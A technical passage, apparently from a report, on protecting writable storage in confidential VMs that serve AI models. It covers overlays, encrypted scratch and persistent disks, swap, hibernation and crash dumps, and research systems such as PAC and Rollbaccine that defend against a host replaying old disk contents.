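When a program changes a file in the lower layer, the kernel first copies the file to the upper layer, so the verified disk stays the same.

systemd can set this up through a kernel command-line option, systemd.volatile. The value "overlay" puts a memory layer over the whole root filesystem. With "state", only /var, the directory for logs and caches, is in memory. With "yes", the VM starts with an empty root in memory and takes only /usr, which holds the programs, from the disk.

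AWS's attestable images keep changes to /etc, /run and /var in memory. Tinfoil's VM mounts its image and weights disks read-only and puts temporary data on a ramdisk it creates at boot.

Copying directories uses memory for every file in them, even those that never change. An overlay uses memory only for new and changed files, but it normally copies a whole file even for a one-byte change. Adding one record to a 2 GB database file would take 2 GB of memory. By default, a tmpfs can grow to half of the machine's memory, so on a VM with 64 GB, a runaway log could take 32 GB from the inference server. A lower limit would make the log's writes fail instead, which is probably less harmful.

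Everything in memory disappears at restart. Losing a cache only causes a delay, for instance while the server recompiles its GPU code. Losing logs is more serious, because the host can restart the VM at any time and erase the record of an intrusion. An owner who needs the logs should have the VM send them to another machine over an encrypted connection. However, a restart also undoes any changes an intruder made to files.

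### Parma: scratch disks with a key for one boot

Some containers write more temporary data than fits in memory. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft puts a VM's temporary data on a disk that only that VM can read, and only until it reboots. Parma is the technology behind Confidential Containers on Azure Container Instances, a service that runs a customer's containers in an SEV-SNP VM.

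Software on the host downloads the container images and tells an agent inside the VM what to mount and run. The host could give harmful instructions, so the customer writes an execution policy that lists what the agent may do. The host puts a hash of the policy in the attestation report's host data field, and the VM checks the policy it receives against that hash. If the host substitutes a different policy and hash, a verifier can see the change in the report.

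A container image consists of layers, each of which can add files to the layers below or replace files in them. Parma mounts every layer as a separate dm-verity disk, and the agent rejects any layer whose root hash is not in the policy. The agent also checks the order of the layers. Otherwise, if one layer contained a library with a known flaw and the next layer replaced that library with a corrected version, the host could reverse their order. Each layer would still match its root hash, but the container would load the flawed library.

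The writable layer sits on top of the verified image, on a scratch disk that the host provides. The VM creates a key in protected memory, uses it to open the disk through dm-crypt and dm-integrity, and erases it once the disk is mounted. The kernel keeps its own copy of the key to read and write the disk, but that copy is lost when the VM stops, and nobody can then decrypt what is left on the disk. The policy can also require scratch disks to be encrypted, which prevents the host from making the agent mount an unencrypted one.

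dm-integrity's check values take up space. A 32-byte value for each 4,096-byte sector adds about 0.8%, but with 512-byte sectors the overhead is 6.25%. The VM also has to write these values separately at each update, which Red Hat warns may slow storage significantly. By default, dm-integrity writes the data twice, first to a journal, so that data and check values still match after a crash. A scratch disk can do without the journal, because its contents are unreadable after a crash anyway.

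Preparing the disk can also delay the boot. A new dm-integrity disk has no valid check values, so the setup tools normally overwrite the whole disk first. At 1 GB per second, this would take more than eight minutes for a 500 GB disk, and a disk that gets a new key at each boot has to be overwritten every time. A builder can skip this step if the VM's software can tolerate read errors from sectors it has never written.

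Johnson and colleagues ran the SPEC2017 processor benchmarks and found that SEV-SNP slowed them by 13% on average, and that the execution policy added less than 1%. The benchmark that read and wrote the most data had the largest overhead, 38%, which they attribute partly to the encrypted scratch disk. That figure also includes the overhead of SEV-SNP's memory protection, so the disk alone probably added less.

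A new key at each boot prevents the host from replaying or comparing sectors across boots. Within one boot, the host can still replay older sectors and, with the default cipher mode, tell when the VM has written the same data to the same place twice.

### Red Hat's persistent images

Parma's scratch disks don't suit the general-purpose images in cloud marketplaces, whose users expect installed packages to survive a restart. Red Hat's engineers start from a dm-verity image and have the VM move from it to an encrypted disk, to avoid encrypting an image that the host has already altered. Esposito and Kuznetsov describe three ways to do this.

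The VM can copy the whole image to the encrypted disk, with dm-verity checking each block as it is read. Sinha calls this simple but inefficient. Copying a 10 GB image would take at least 4 seconds at the 2.53 GB per second that Sommer and colleagues measured for dm-verity, and at least 100 seconds on a cloud disk limited to 100 MB per second. The VM also needs space for a second copy.

An encrypted overlay leaves the verified image in place and puts the upper layer on an encrypted disk, which needs space only for the changes. Esposito and Kuznetsov said in their talk that systemd's standard tools couldn't yet do this for a whole root filesystem, but that a solution for /usr was on its way. In that design, the root hash of a separate /usr partition goes on the command line as "usrhash", systemd-repart creates an encrypted root, and an overlay makes /usr writable. By June 2026, according to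 Sinha, systemd supported encrypted overlays through its mechanism for system and configuration extensions.

#### Copying in the background with dm-clone

dm-clone presents a writable disk that looks complete from the start, while the kernel copies the data in the background. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-clone* page, it divides the disk into regions, usually of 4 KB, and works like this:

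- If the VM reads a region that the kernel has already copied, the data comes from the destination disk. Otherwise it comes from the source.
- If the VM writes to a region that the kernel has not copied, the kernel copies it first. It skips the copy if the write replaces the whole region.
- A small metadata disk records which regions are ready on the destination.
- When the copying is complete, the VM can stop using both the source and the metadata disk.

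Esposito and Kuznetsov expect dm-clone to have almost no effect on boot time and say it could simplify complex disk layouts. Its copying may take a long time on a busy server, because it pauses while programs use the disks. It might also never finish, because if the kernel can't read part of the source, it logs an error and keeps trying indefinitely. A host that altered one block of the verified image could therefore keep the VM dependent on the source disk.

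In a confidential VM, dm-clone's source has to be the dm-verity device, and its destination has to be encrypted. The metadata also needs protection, because if the host could mark an updated region as not yet copied, the VM would go back to reading the original image's version. The examples in *clonetab(5)*, the manual page for systemd's dm-clone settings, use ordinary disks, so a builder has to set up the protective layers separately.

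#### What systemd has released

| Feature | First version of systemd |
|---|---|
| dm-integrity for encrypted volumes that systemd-repart creates | 260 (March 2026) |
| An image policy that requires integrity protection on encrypted volumes | 260 |
| Merging extensions for the main system from the initramfs | 261 (June 2026) |
| Allowing only programs on signed dm-verity disks to run | 261 |
| Setting up dm-clone disks at boot | 262 (September 2026) |

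The entries for version 260 come from systemd's *CHANGES WITH 260* (2026). OpenNET's *Выпуск системного менеджера systemd 262* (2026) confirms that the finished version 262 included dm-clone support. Systemd can now set up authenticated encryption, but it remains experimental in LUKS2, according to Sinha.

Whittaker (2026) reports in *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* that version 262 entered Debian's unstable branch on its release day, 22 September, and that Fedora had prepared packages for Fedora 45. Stable distributions will probably take longer to include it.

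### Changed files above a verified disk

A persistent overlay lets altered system files survive a reboot, a problem that the root hash had solved. Suppose a verified /usr contains a Python file that makes a chat server delete its users' prompts. An intruder who briefly gains administrator rights saves a changed version at the same path, and the kernel writes it to the encrypted upper layer.

After the next restart, the launch measurement and the root hash are unchanged, and every read from the verified disk passes its check. But the server loads the changed file because the kernel looks in the upper layer first. dm-verity doesn't detect the change because the VM never reads the original file.

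An overlay in memory can hide a file in the same way, but only until the VM restarts. With a persistent overlay, a verifier can check what the lower layer contains but not which of its files the VM uses.

Software changes saved in a persistent overlay survive a restart without altering a VM's measurements, because the measured boot files and the root hash stay the same. This is an exception to AWS's statement that software changes which survive a restart will alter the measurements.

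If the upper layer has authenticated encryption, the host can't add a file of its own without the key. But it can restore an older version of the upper layer, which might remove a security update the customer had installed.

A writable /etc can have much the same effect without an overlay. systemd gives service definitions in /etc priority over those in /usr, so a changed definition in /etc could start the wrong program after every restart.

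With a full copy or dm-clone, the VM eventually stops reading the verified disk. The root hash on the command line then identifies only the image that the encrypted disk was supposed to start from. A verifier would also need evidence that the VM made the copy itself, and even that evidence would not show what had changed on the encrypted disk since.

systemd has a partial remedy in RestrictFileSystemAccess=, the setting in the table that limits which programs can run. The draft notes for version 262 extend it to overlays, so that programs from a signed and verified lower layer can run but those in a writable upper layer can't. This requires Linux 7.2 or later, and on older kernels the setting blocks every program in an overlay.

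The setting restricts only the execution of binaries. Much of vLLM is written in Python, and the interpreter reads Python files as data, so it would probably still load the changed file in the example. The setting doesn't cover configuration files either. A service whose users rely on attestation would do better to keep its programs and configuration files read-only and use persistent disks only for data.

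### Tinfoil's persistent volumes

Tinfoil offers optional persistent volumes to customers who run their own containers. A volume becomes writable only after the VM receives a key that the customer holds. Tinfoil encrypts the contents and protects their integrity, but it warns in its documentation that the host can replay older sectors or restore an older copy of the whole disk. Tinfoil treats the contents as data rather than code, and attestation doesn't cover them.

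This is reasonable for a collection of documents. But if the customer's program loads plug-ins, scripts or a chatbot's standing instructions from the volume, the volume affects the program's behaviour as much as the measured code does. The service's users can't detect this from the attestation report alone, though they could if the source code were public. Old data can also be harmful, for example if the host restores a database from before the customer closed an employee's account.

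A persistent volume also lets the host compare many versions of the encrypted disk over time. Red Hat says that more research is needed on how well ciphers such as XTS resist this kind of analysis. The concern is greater for a volume that keeps one key for years than for a scratch disk with a new key at each boot.

### Swap

When memory runs short, the VM's kernel can move pages that programs haven't used recently to a swap disk and read them back later. The processor encrypts a page only while it is in the VM's private memory. To write the page to an unencrypted swap disk, the kernel copies its contents into a buffer shared with the host, where the host can read them.

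Linux drops unchanged pages that came from files instead of swapping them out. It reads them again when it needs them, through dm-verity if the files are on a verified disk. It doesn't swap out kernel memory either, so the disk keys that dm-crypt is using stay in RAM.

Linux swaps the private memory of programs unless they lock it in place. In an inference server, this memory can contain prompts, answers, the private key for encrypted connections and any weights that the server has copied into its own buffers. Linux also swaps tmpfs files, so unencrypted swap can expose the logs and temporary files that the builder put in memory to protect.

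With AES-XTS alone, the host can't read the pages, but it can corrupt them or return earlier versions. Corruption might crash the program, but if the corrupted bytes were part of a model's weights, the program might continue with wrong values. With dm-integrity, the VM detects corrupted pages but not earlier versions.

#### A new key at each boot

systemd can encrypt swap under a fresh random key every time the VM starts. The builder adds a line to the file /etc/crypttab that names the swap disk and takes the key from the kernel's random number generator. This setup uses dm-crypt without LUKS, so the host has no header to forge. Pages from an earlier boot are useless to the host, because they decrypt to garbage under the new key.

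The usual configuration has no check values, so a builder who wants them has to add dm-integrity. In principle, the VM could keep the check values in its protected memory, since it never needs them after a restart. It could then also detect old pages replayed from earlier in the same boot. At 16 bytes for each 4,096-byte page, the values would use memory equal to about 0.4% of the swap disk's size.

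#### Compressed swap in memory

zram is a swap device that compresses pages and keeps them in memory. The pages stay under the processor's protection unless the builder also gives zram a disk for overflow. Compression costs processor time, and how much memory it saves depends on the data. Text usually compresses well, but model weights often don't.

zswap is easy to confuse with zram, but it is a compressed cache in front of an ordinary swap disk. When the cache is full, the kernel writes pages to that disk. systemd's MemoryZSwapWriteback= setting can prevent this for one service, and version 261 added a default for all services. The setting has no effect if zswap itself is off, in which case pages go straight to the swap disk.

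#### Turning swap off

Without swap, the kernel may have to kill a program when memory runs out. An inference server's memory use is fairly predictable, so buying enough memory seems better than relying on encrypted swap.

Leaving swap out of the image may not disable it, because systemd can find swap partitions in a disk's partition table and turn them on automatically. The table is on the host's disk, and a partition's root hash doesn't cover it. The builder can switch off this discovery by putting systemd.swap=no on the measured command line.

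Tinfoil's design appears to leave the VM no disk for swap, because the image's disks are read-only and temporary files go to a ramdisk. But neither Tinfoil's architecture description nor AWS's page on attestable images mentions swap, so an owner who relies on having no swap should check the image's settings.

### Hibernation and crash dumps

Hibernation saves the contents of memory to a swap disk and switches the machine off. The saved image includes kernel memory, so it contains disk keys that ordinary swap doesn't expose. A key that lasts for one boot can't protect the image, because the VM needs that key again to resume.

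Resuming is also dangerous because the measured kernel starts, reads the saved image and hands control to the system inside it. If the host could supply that image, it would control what the VM ran, and the launch measurement would still match the approved kernel. Even with authenticated encryption, the host could supply an older image. A cloud server rarely needs to hibernate, so the builder can put nohibernate on the measured command line, which disables both saving and resuming.

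A crash dump can contain the same secrets. Linux's kdump feature reserves some memory for a second kernel, which starts after a panic and saves the first kernel's memory to a disk or another machine. If dm-verity's panic_on_corruption option is on, the host can cause a panic by altering a block, and if the dump goes to an unencrypted disk, the host can then read the VM's memory. An owner who wants the VM to panic on tampering should turn kdump off or encrypt the dumps so that only the owner can read them.

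When a program crashes, systemd can save a dump of its memory, normally under /var. The dump stays protected if /var is in memory, but it needs encryption if /var is on a disk. For a server that handles other people's prompts, the safest choice is to store no dumps.

### Protection by type of storage

In this table, "attested" means a verifier can tell from the attestation report what the storage contains. The entries for LUKS2 volumes assume the VM has checked the header, and those for protected memory assume the VM never swaps to a disk.

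| Storage | Secret | Authentic | Fresh | Attested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directories or an overlay in protected memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the verified files they start from |
| zram | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scratch disk or swap with a per-boot key | Yes | No | Only against data from earlier boots | No |
| Scratch disk or swap with a per-boot key and dm-integrity | Yes | Yes, for each sector | Only against data from earlier boots | No, though Parma's report covers the policy that requires encryption |
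| Persistent encrypted overlay with dm-integrity | Yes | Yes, for each sector | No | Only the verified lower layer |
| Full copy or dm-clone on an encrypted disk with dm-integrity | Yes | Yes, for each sector | No | Only the source image |
| Tinfoil's persistent volumes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hibernation image with authenticated encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unencrypted swap, hibernation image or crash dump | No | No | No | No |

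## Old disk contents played back: Rollbaccine and PAC

A host that stores an encrypted disk can copy it today and put the copy back next month. Authenticated encryption doesn't prevent this. The check value for a sector is roughly

t = MAC(K, sector number ‖ data)

where K is a key that the host doesn't have. The host can't compute t for a sector that it has altered or moved, but if it saved an old sector together with its t, it can restore both, and the equation still holds. Adding a version number to the input would help only if the VM knew the current version of every sector. If the VM kept that list on the disk, the host could restore an old list too.

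The host can restore old contents to selected sectors instead of the whole disk. Red Hat points out that Linux disk encryption doesn't randomise where data is stored. A host that starts its own VM from the same public image can therefore guess which sectors hold the important data.

### During a run and across a restart

A running VM can detect old sectors by keeping check values in its protected memory, but a restart erases those values. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose check values for a 600 GB disk took up 2.4 GB of memory.

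After a restart, the VM cannot distinguish a disk rolled back to last month's contents from one left by a power cut, because the sectors are valid in both cases.

Chu and colleagues give the example of a program that guards a PIN and allows ten guesses. For each guess, the program does the following:

1. It reads the number of earlier guesses from a file and adds one.
2. If the result is more than 10, it refuses the guess.
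3. Otherwise it writes the result to the file and calls fsync, which returns only when the data is safely on the disk.
4. It compares the guess with the real PIN.

The host can copy the disk while the guess count is zero, make ten guesses, crash the VM, restore the copy and start again. Guessing a four-digit PIN this way would take at most 1,000 rounds.

Without the call to fsync, the host could crash the VM before the new count reached the disk. Rollback protection wouldn't help, because the disk would never have held a newer count.

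The host can also start two VMs from the same disk and send different customers to each, which Giantsidi and colleagues call a forking attack. Each VM sees a consistent disk, but neither receives the other's updates.

### A hash tree for a writable disk

dm-verity's hash tree covers a disk that never changes. A hash tree can also protect a writable disk if the VM updates part of the tree at every write. Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings*, describe a binary version, in which each leaf is the check value of one block and each higher node is the hash of its two children.

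Take a disk with eight blocks, numbered 0 to 7. L0 to L7 are the leaves, N0 to N3 each cover two blocks, M0 and M1 each cover four, and R is the root. Writing new data to block 3 changes four values:

L3 = MAC(K, new block 3)

N1 = H(L2 ‖ L3)

M0 = H(N0 ‖ N1)

R = H(M0 ‖ M1)

The VM may have to read L2, N0 and M1 from the host's disk, so it must check them against the old root before using them to compute the new one. Otherwise the host could supply an old L2, and the new root would then match an old block 2.

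A 1 TiB disk has 2^28 blocks of 4 KiB, so each write to a balanced binary tree needs 28 hashes above the leaf. A wide tree like dm-verity's would have only four levels, but the VM would hash a full 4 KiB block at each level. Burke and colleagues say their earlier work found that wide trees have high overhead on large writable disks.

The root is only 32 bytes, but any change to the disk's contents changes it. The VM can keep the root in memory during a run, but it also needs a copy that survives a restart and that the host can't replace with an older one. The usual method is to sign the root together with the value of a counter that can only go up. After a restart, the VM accepts a signed root only if the value signed with it equals the counter's current value.

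The VM therefore needs a trustworthy counter, which SEV-SNP and TDX don't provide. Early versions of SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs, had counters, but Sommer and colleagues report that using them took 60 to 250 milliseconds and wore them out within days. A virtual TPM can offer a counter, but a host that stores the TPM's state could presumably restore an old copy of it along with the old disk. The remaining option is to keep the counter with a trusted party elsewhere, which the VM has to contact over the network whenever it saves a new root.

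### PAC: checking reads immediately and updating the tree later

Updating the tree takes much longer than checking a block against it. In tests by Burke and colleagues, an update took a median of 25 microseconds. A check took about 2 microseconds, because the VM nearly always had an already verified hash in memory.

Some earlier systems postponed both jobs and did them in large batches. Burke and colleagues found that programs had unverified data for an average of 0.8 seconds with batches of 100,000 requests, and about 8 seconds with batches of a million. In that time, a server could have acted on old data and sent out the result.

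Their own system, PAC (partially asynchronous integrity checking), postpones only the updates:

- **Write.** The VM writes the encrypted block to the disk and puts its new check value in a queue in protected memory. A background thread updates the tree. If the program writes the same block again before then, the newer value replaces the queued one, which saves an update.
- **Read.** The VM checks the block before the program gets it, using the queue if the block has an entry there and the tree otherwise.
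- **fsync.** The program waits until the queue is empty and the VM has saved the new root.

The host decides when the VM's processors run. Without the rule for fsync, it could delay the background thread indefinitely so that the saved root never advanced, and then roll the disk back to the beginning.

Giantsidi and colleagues list PAC among systems whose reads can temporarily return old data. This seems to be a mistake, because PAC's design verifies every read before returning the data. The description fits the batching systems that PAC was meant to improve on.

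#### How fast PAC is

Burke and colleagues tested PAC on a 48-core AMD server with fast local drives. By default, 99% of operations were writes, each operation covered 32 KB, and the program flushed its data to the disk after every 1,000 writes. They compared PAC with their earlier hash tree, which adjusts its shape to give frequently used blocks shorter paths.

| Condition | PAC's throughput |
|---|---|
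| Standard test | About 500 MB/s, or 2.5 times the earlier tree's |
| Operations of 256 KB | 5.5 times the earlier tree's |
| Mostly reads | The same as the earlier tree's |
| At least 1,000 writes between flushes | More than 85% of that of authenticated encryption without a tree |
| Fewer than 100 writes between flushes | Little or no gain over the earlier tree |

The paper's headline figures, 5.5 times and 85%, therefore apply to favourable conditions. The PIN program, which flushes after every guess, would gain almost nothing. Burke and colleagues suggest tuning programs to flush less often, which is reasonable for a bulk import but not for a database that guarantees each completed transaction is safe.

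The test also used a 5-millisecond pause at each flush in place of a real counter, so PAC still needs another system to keep its root. The server's processor predates SEV-SNP, so the results don't include the overhead of a current confidential VM.

PAC doesn't guarantee recovery after a crash. It writes blocks to the disk before it updates the tree, so a power cut could leave some blocks newer than the saved root, and these would fail their checks. The owner might then lose access to good data, though the VM would never accept old data.

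### Rollbaccine: copies of the disk on other machines

Rollbaccine copies the whole disk to one or more backup VMs, which are also confidential VMs, and the main VM sends them each write. Rollbaccine works below the filesystem, at the same level as dm-crypt, so programs and filesystems need no changes.

When a program calls fsync on Linux, the filesystem flags the resulting disk writes as ones that must survive a crash. Rollbaccine waits for the backups to confirm that they have received a flagged write and everything before it. It sends other writes in the background, because waiting for the backups at every write would be slow and an ordinary disk may lose unflagged writes in a crash anyway.

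After a restart, the VM gets the check values from the most up-to-date backup, compares its whole disk with them and replaces any sector that doesn't match. In one test this took nearly seven minutes for the 600 GB disk, almost all of it spent reading. A restarted VM also gets a new identity, which a separate replicated service records, so a host that fakes a crash can't keep the old VM running as a second valid copy.

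#### The guarantee and its assumptions

Chu and colleagues distinguish detecting a rollback from resisting it. A system that only detects rollback refuses to continue with old data, and the current data may be lost, while one that resists rollback returns to a state the disk could have reached after an ordinary crash. They prove that Rollbaccine resists rollback, and it passed all 577 of their generated crash tests.

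The proof allows for up to f failed or rolled-back machines, where the owner chooses f. Rollbaccine uses f backups by default, so protecting against one failure takes two VMs. This assumes that the machines fail independently, but a cloud provider that runs all of them could attack them together. Rollbaccine would still detect the rollback, but it couldn't recover.

Chu and colleagues argue that providers have a reason not to do this because the customer would notice and could take action. That seems optimistic for a single incident, which the customer might mistake for an ordinary outage. The customer could put a backup with a second provider, but each fsync would then wait for a longer network trip than the 0.3-millisecond one in their tests.

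#### The 19% and the 71%

The baseline was an Azure confidential VM with a local, unreplicated disk. Latency for the PostgreSQL database rose by 19%, the paper's headline figure, and its throughput fell by 15%. Throughput fell by at most 5% on HDFS, a distributed filesystem, and hardly changed on a simulated web server. Throughput fell by 71% on Varmail, a simulated mail server that calls fsync every four operations.

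PostgreSQL also has to flush every transaction, but in this test it was limited mainly by transactions competing for the same data. A database with less contention might slow down more. In tests of the disk alone, throughput fell by up to 21% for reads and 45% for writes, and the latency of flushed writes rose by up to 433%.

A local disk is a demanding baseline for comparison. Azure's own replicated disk, which does not protect against rollback, reduced PostgreSQL's throughput by 35%. A customer who already uses such a disk might lose no speed with Rollbaccine, but would have to pay for a second confidential VM.

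Sommer and colleagues tested Rollbaccine by saving a 105 GB training checkpoint of the language model Llama 3 8B. Rollbaccine wrote 5.61 GB per second, compared with about 6.5 for an ordinary filesystem, so the save would take about 19 seconds instead of 16. They replicated its metadata locally, so the test probably left out most of the network delay.

#### The comparison with Nimble

*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes a service that helps programs check whether data from storage is the latest version. Several small trusted programs, each in its own protected environment, keep an append-only ledger of updates. The service remains available if a minority of these programs crash. The paper reports latencies of under 3.2 milliseconds with storage in memory and 30 milliseconds with a cloud database.

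Programs must be adapted to use Nimble, which Chu and colleagues say took three person-months for HDFS. They found Rollbaccine 208 times as fast as the adapted HDFS on operations that change files, but they had turned off Nimble's batching, which Nimble's developers had used to record 100 writes at a time.

Turning batching off makes the guarantees comparable. With batches of 100, the host could undo writes that a program had already treated as safe, and all ten PIN guesses would fit in one batch. But someone who uses Nimble with batching wouldn't see a 208-times speed-up. Nimble can also protect data in a provider's existing storage service, an advantage this test doesn't measure. Rollbaccine could protect such a service only if the provider ran the service on it.

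### Keeping only a short record elsewhere

An owner who can accept rollback detection without automatic recovery doesn't need a second copy of the disk. Giantsidi and colleagues propose ShieldFS, in which the VM sends a trusted registry a short record identifying the filesystem's root and the end of its log of recent changes. The registry runs on several confidential VMs and stores 216 bytes per filesystem.

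At each fsync, the VM waits for the registry to accept the new record. When a VM mounts the filesystem, the registry checks its attestation, ends any other VM's session and returns the latest record. Ending the other session prevents forking. If the disk doesn't match the record, the mount fails and the owner has to use a separate backup.

Giantsidi and colleagues built this into the filesystem ZFS. Most tests ran less than 10% slower than plain ZFS, but Varmail and one database test that overwrites random entries were 1.7 times slower. Without the registry, Varmail was only 2.5% slower, so nearly all the slowdown came from waiting for the network. During a registry outage, calls to fsync block and no VM can mount the filesystem.

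The final version detected all 63 attacks tried against it. An early prototype missed a change to the first block of the log because its designers wrongly assumed that another check covered it. An owner should probably be wary of building a scheme like this from scratch.

CVM-Store, the system from Sommer and colleagues, reduces the waiting by grouping writes into epochs and updating an outside counter once per epoch. With a simulated 5-millisecond network delay, updating the counter at every operation added up to 9.7% overhead, compared with close to 2.5% for epochs of about 280 milliseconds. The host can then discard the last epoch or two, which is fine for a training checkpoint but not for the PIN counter.

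| System | What it needs outside the VM | After a rollback | Do programs need changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | A counter or other safe place for the root | Refuses the old data | No |
| Rollbaccine | Copies of the disk on backup VMs | Restores the current data from a backup | No |
| Nimble | A replicated ledger | Detects the old data | Yes |
| ShieldFS | A replicated registry | Refuses to mount the disk | No |
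| CVM-Store | A counter service | Refuses the old data | Yes |

Chu and colleagues credit Nimble with recovery as well as detection, but its own abstract mentions only detection.

### What Linux offers today

A hash tree with an external record of its root works against replay, with tolerable overhead for programs that don't flush constantly. In May 2026, Red Hat wrote that there didn't seem to be a good strategy or appropriate mechanisms in Linux for preventing replay. This was too pessimistic about strategy, since the papers on PAC and Rollbaccine had been out for a year.

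Red Hat's judgement about mechanisms seems right. PAC and Rollbaccine are research code that an owner would have to install and maintain, while the standard Linux layers, dm-crypt and dm-integrity, store all their state on the disk. Adding a writable hash tree to Linux would solve only part of the problem, because no software inside the VM can retain the latest root hash across a restart.

If the owner already runs a key server, the VM contacts it at every start, so the server could return the latest root together with the disk key. The VM would also have to report each new root while it ran, which current key servers aren't designed for. A VM that unlocks its disk with a virtual TPM, without using the network, can't get the latest root this way.

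### Rollbacks that the owner wants

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) object in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that rollback protection usually treats every return to an earlier state as an attack. Administrators often need to go back, for instance when a new release crashes or is misconfigured. If the protection prevents this, they may be tempted to turn it off during an emergency.

Their system, Rebound, records a rollback as a new state. Suppose an administrator has deployed releases 1, 2 and 3 and wants to return to release 1. Rebound creates state 4, which has the same contents as release 1 and a note of where they came from. The counter goes up as usual, so the host still can't present the original state 1 as current.

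Rebound keeps a list of versions, a list of named snapshots and an audit log, each with its own hash tree. It combines the three roots into one,

R = H(R_versions ‖ R_snapshots ‖ R_log)

and signs R with the counter value. This prevents a less obvious attack, in which the host shows the administrator an old list of snapshots so that they choose a version with a known flaw. Rebound checks the list against the current R, so an old list fails.

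An owner can also withdraw a version permanently. Rebound adds a marker called a tombstone and then refuses to restore that version. A malicious administrator could still restore a flawed version that nobody had withdrawn, but the log would record the restoration. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve destructive commands, but leave that to future work.

In tests with software releases on SEV-SNP machines, Rebound added less than a second to two small builds and about 10 seconds to a SQLite build that normally takes 220 seconds. A single update takes about 0.4 seconds per object even with no history, which is fine for a release but far too slow for individual disk writes. Rebound also needs a trustworthy counter, for example from a TPM or a separate service.

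### Old images that still verify

The host can also roll back a read-only disk by starting a VM from an older image. If version 2 of an image fixes a flaw, the host can still start version 1, because its disk matches the root hash for that version. The verifier can defend against this only by removing version 1's measurement from its list of accepted values, as with the unpatched images in the LUKS2 case.

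The same is true of a read-only volume of model weights. Sommer and colleagues note that old weights can bring back known vulnerabilities such as backdoors, and those weights will still match their old root hash.

Protecting the data against rollback doesn't prevent the return of vulnerable code. Giantsidi and colleagues exclude this problem from their threat model and leave it to the policy that decides which VMs may mount a filesystem. If that policy still accepts version 1, the registry will give a flawed VM access to the newest data.

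If the verifier reads its list from storage that the host controls, the host can restore a copy from before the withdrawal, and any signature on that copy will still be valid. The list therefore needs rollback protection too. Rebound's tombstones would suit it well, since they record that an owner withdrew a version and let the owner openly reinstate other old versions.

During an upgrade, an operator usually has to accept both the old and new measurements for a while to keep the service available. The host can choose the old version throughout that period, so the period should be short when the update fixes a serious flaw.

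Giantsidi and colleagues also suggest a way to find out later which versions have had access to the data. Each time the VM starts, its program first writes its attestation report to an append-only file on the protected filesystem. Because the host can't roll that file back, an auditor can see whether an old image ever opened the disk. This works only if every image that the policy accepts, including old ones, writes the entry.
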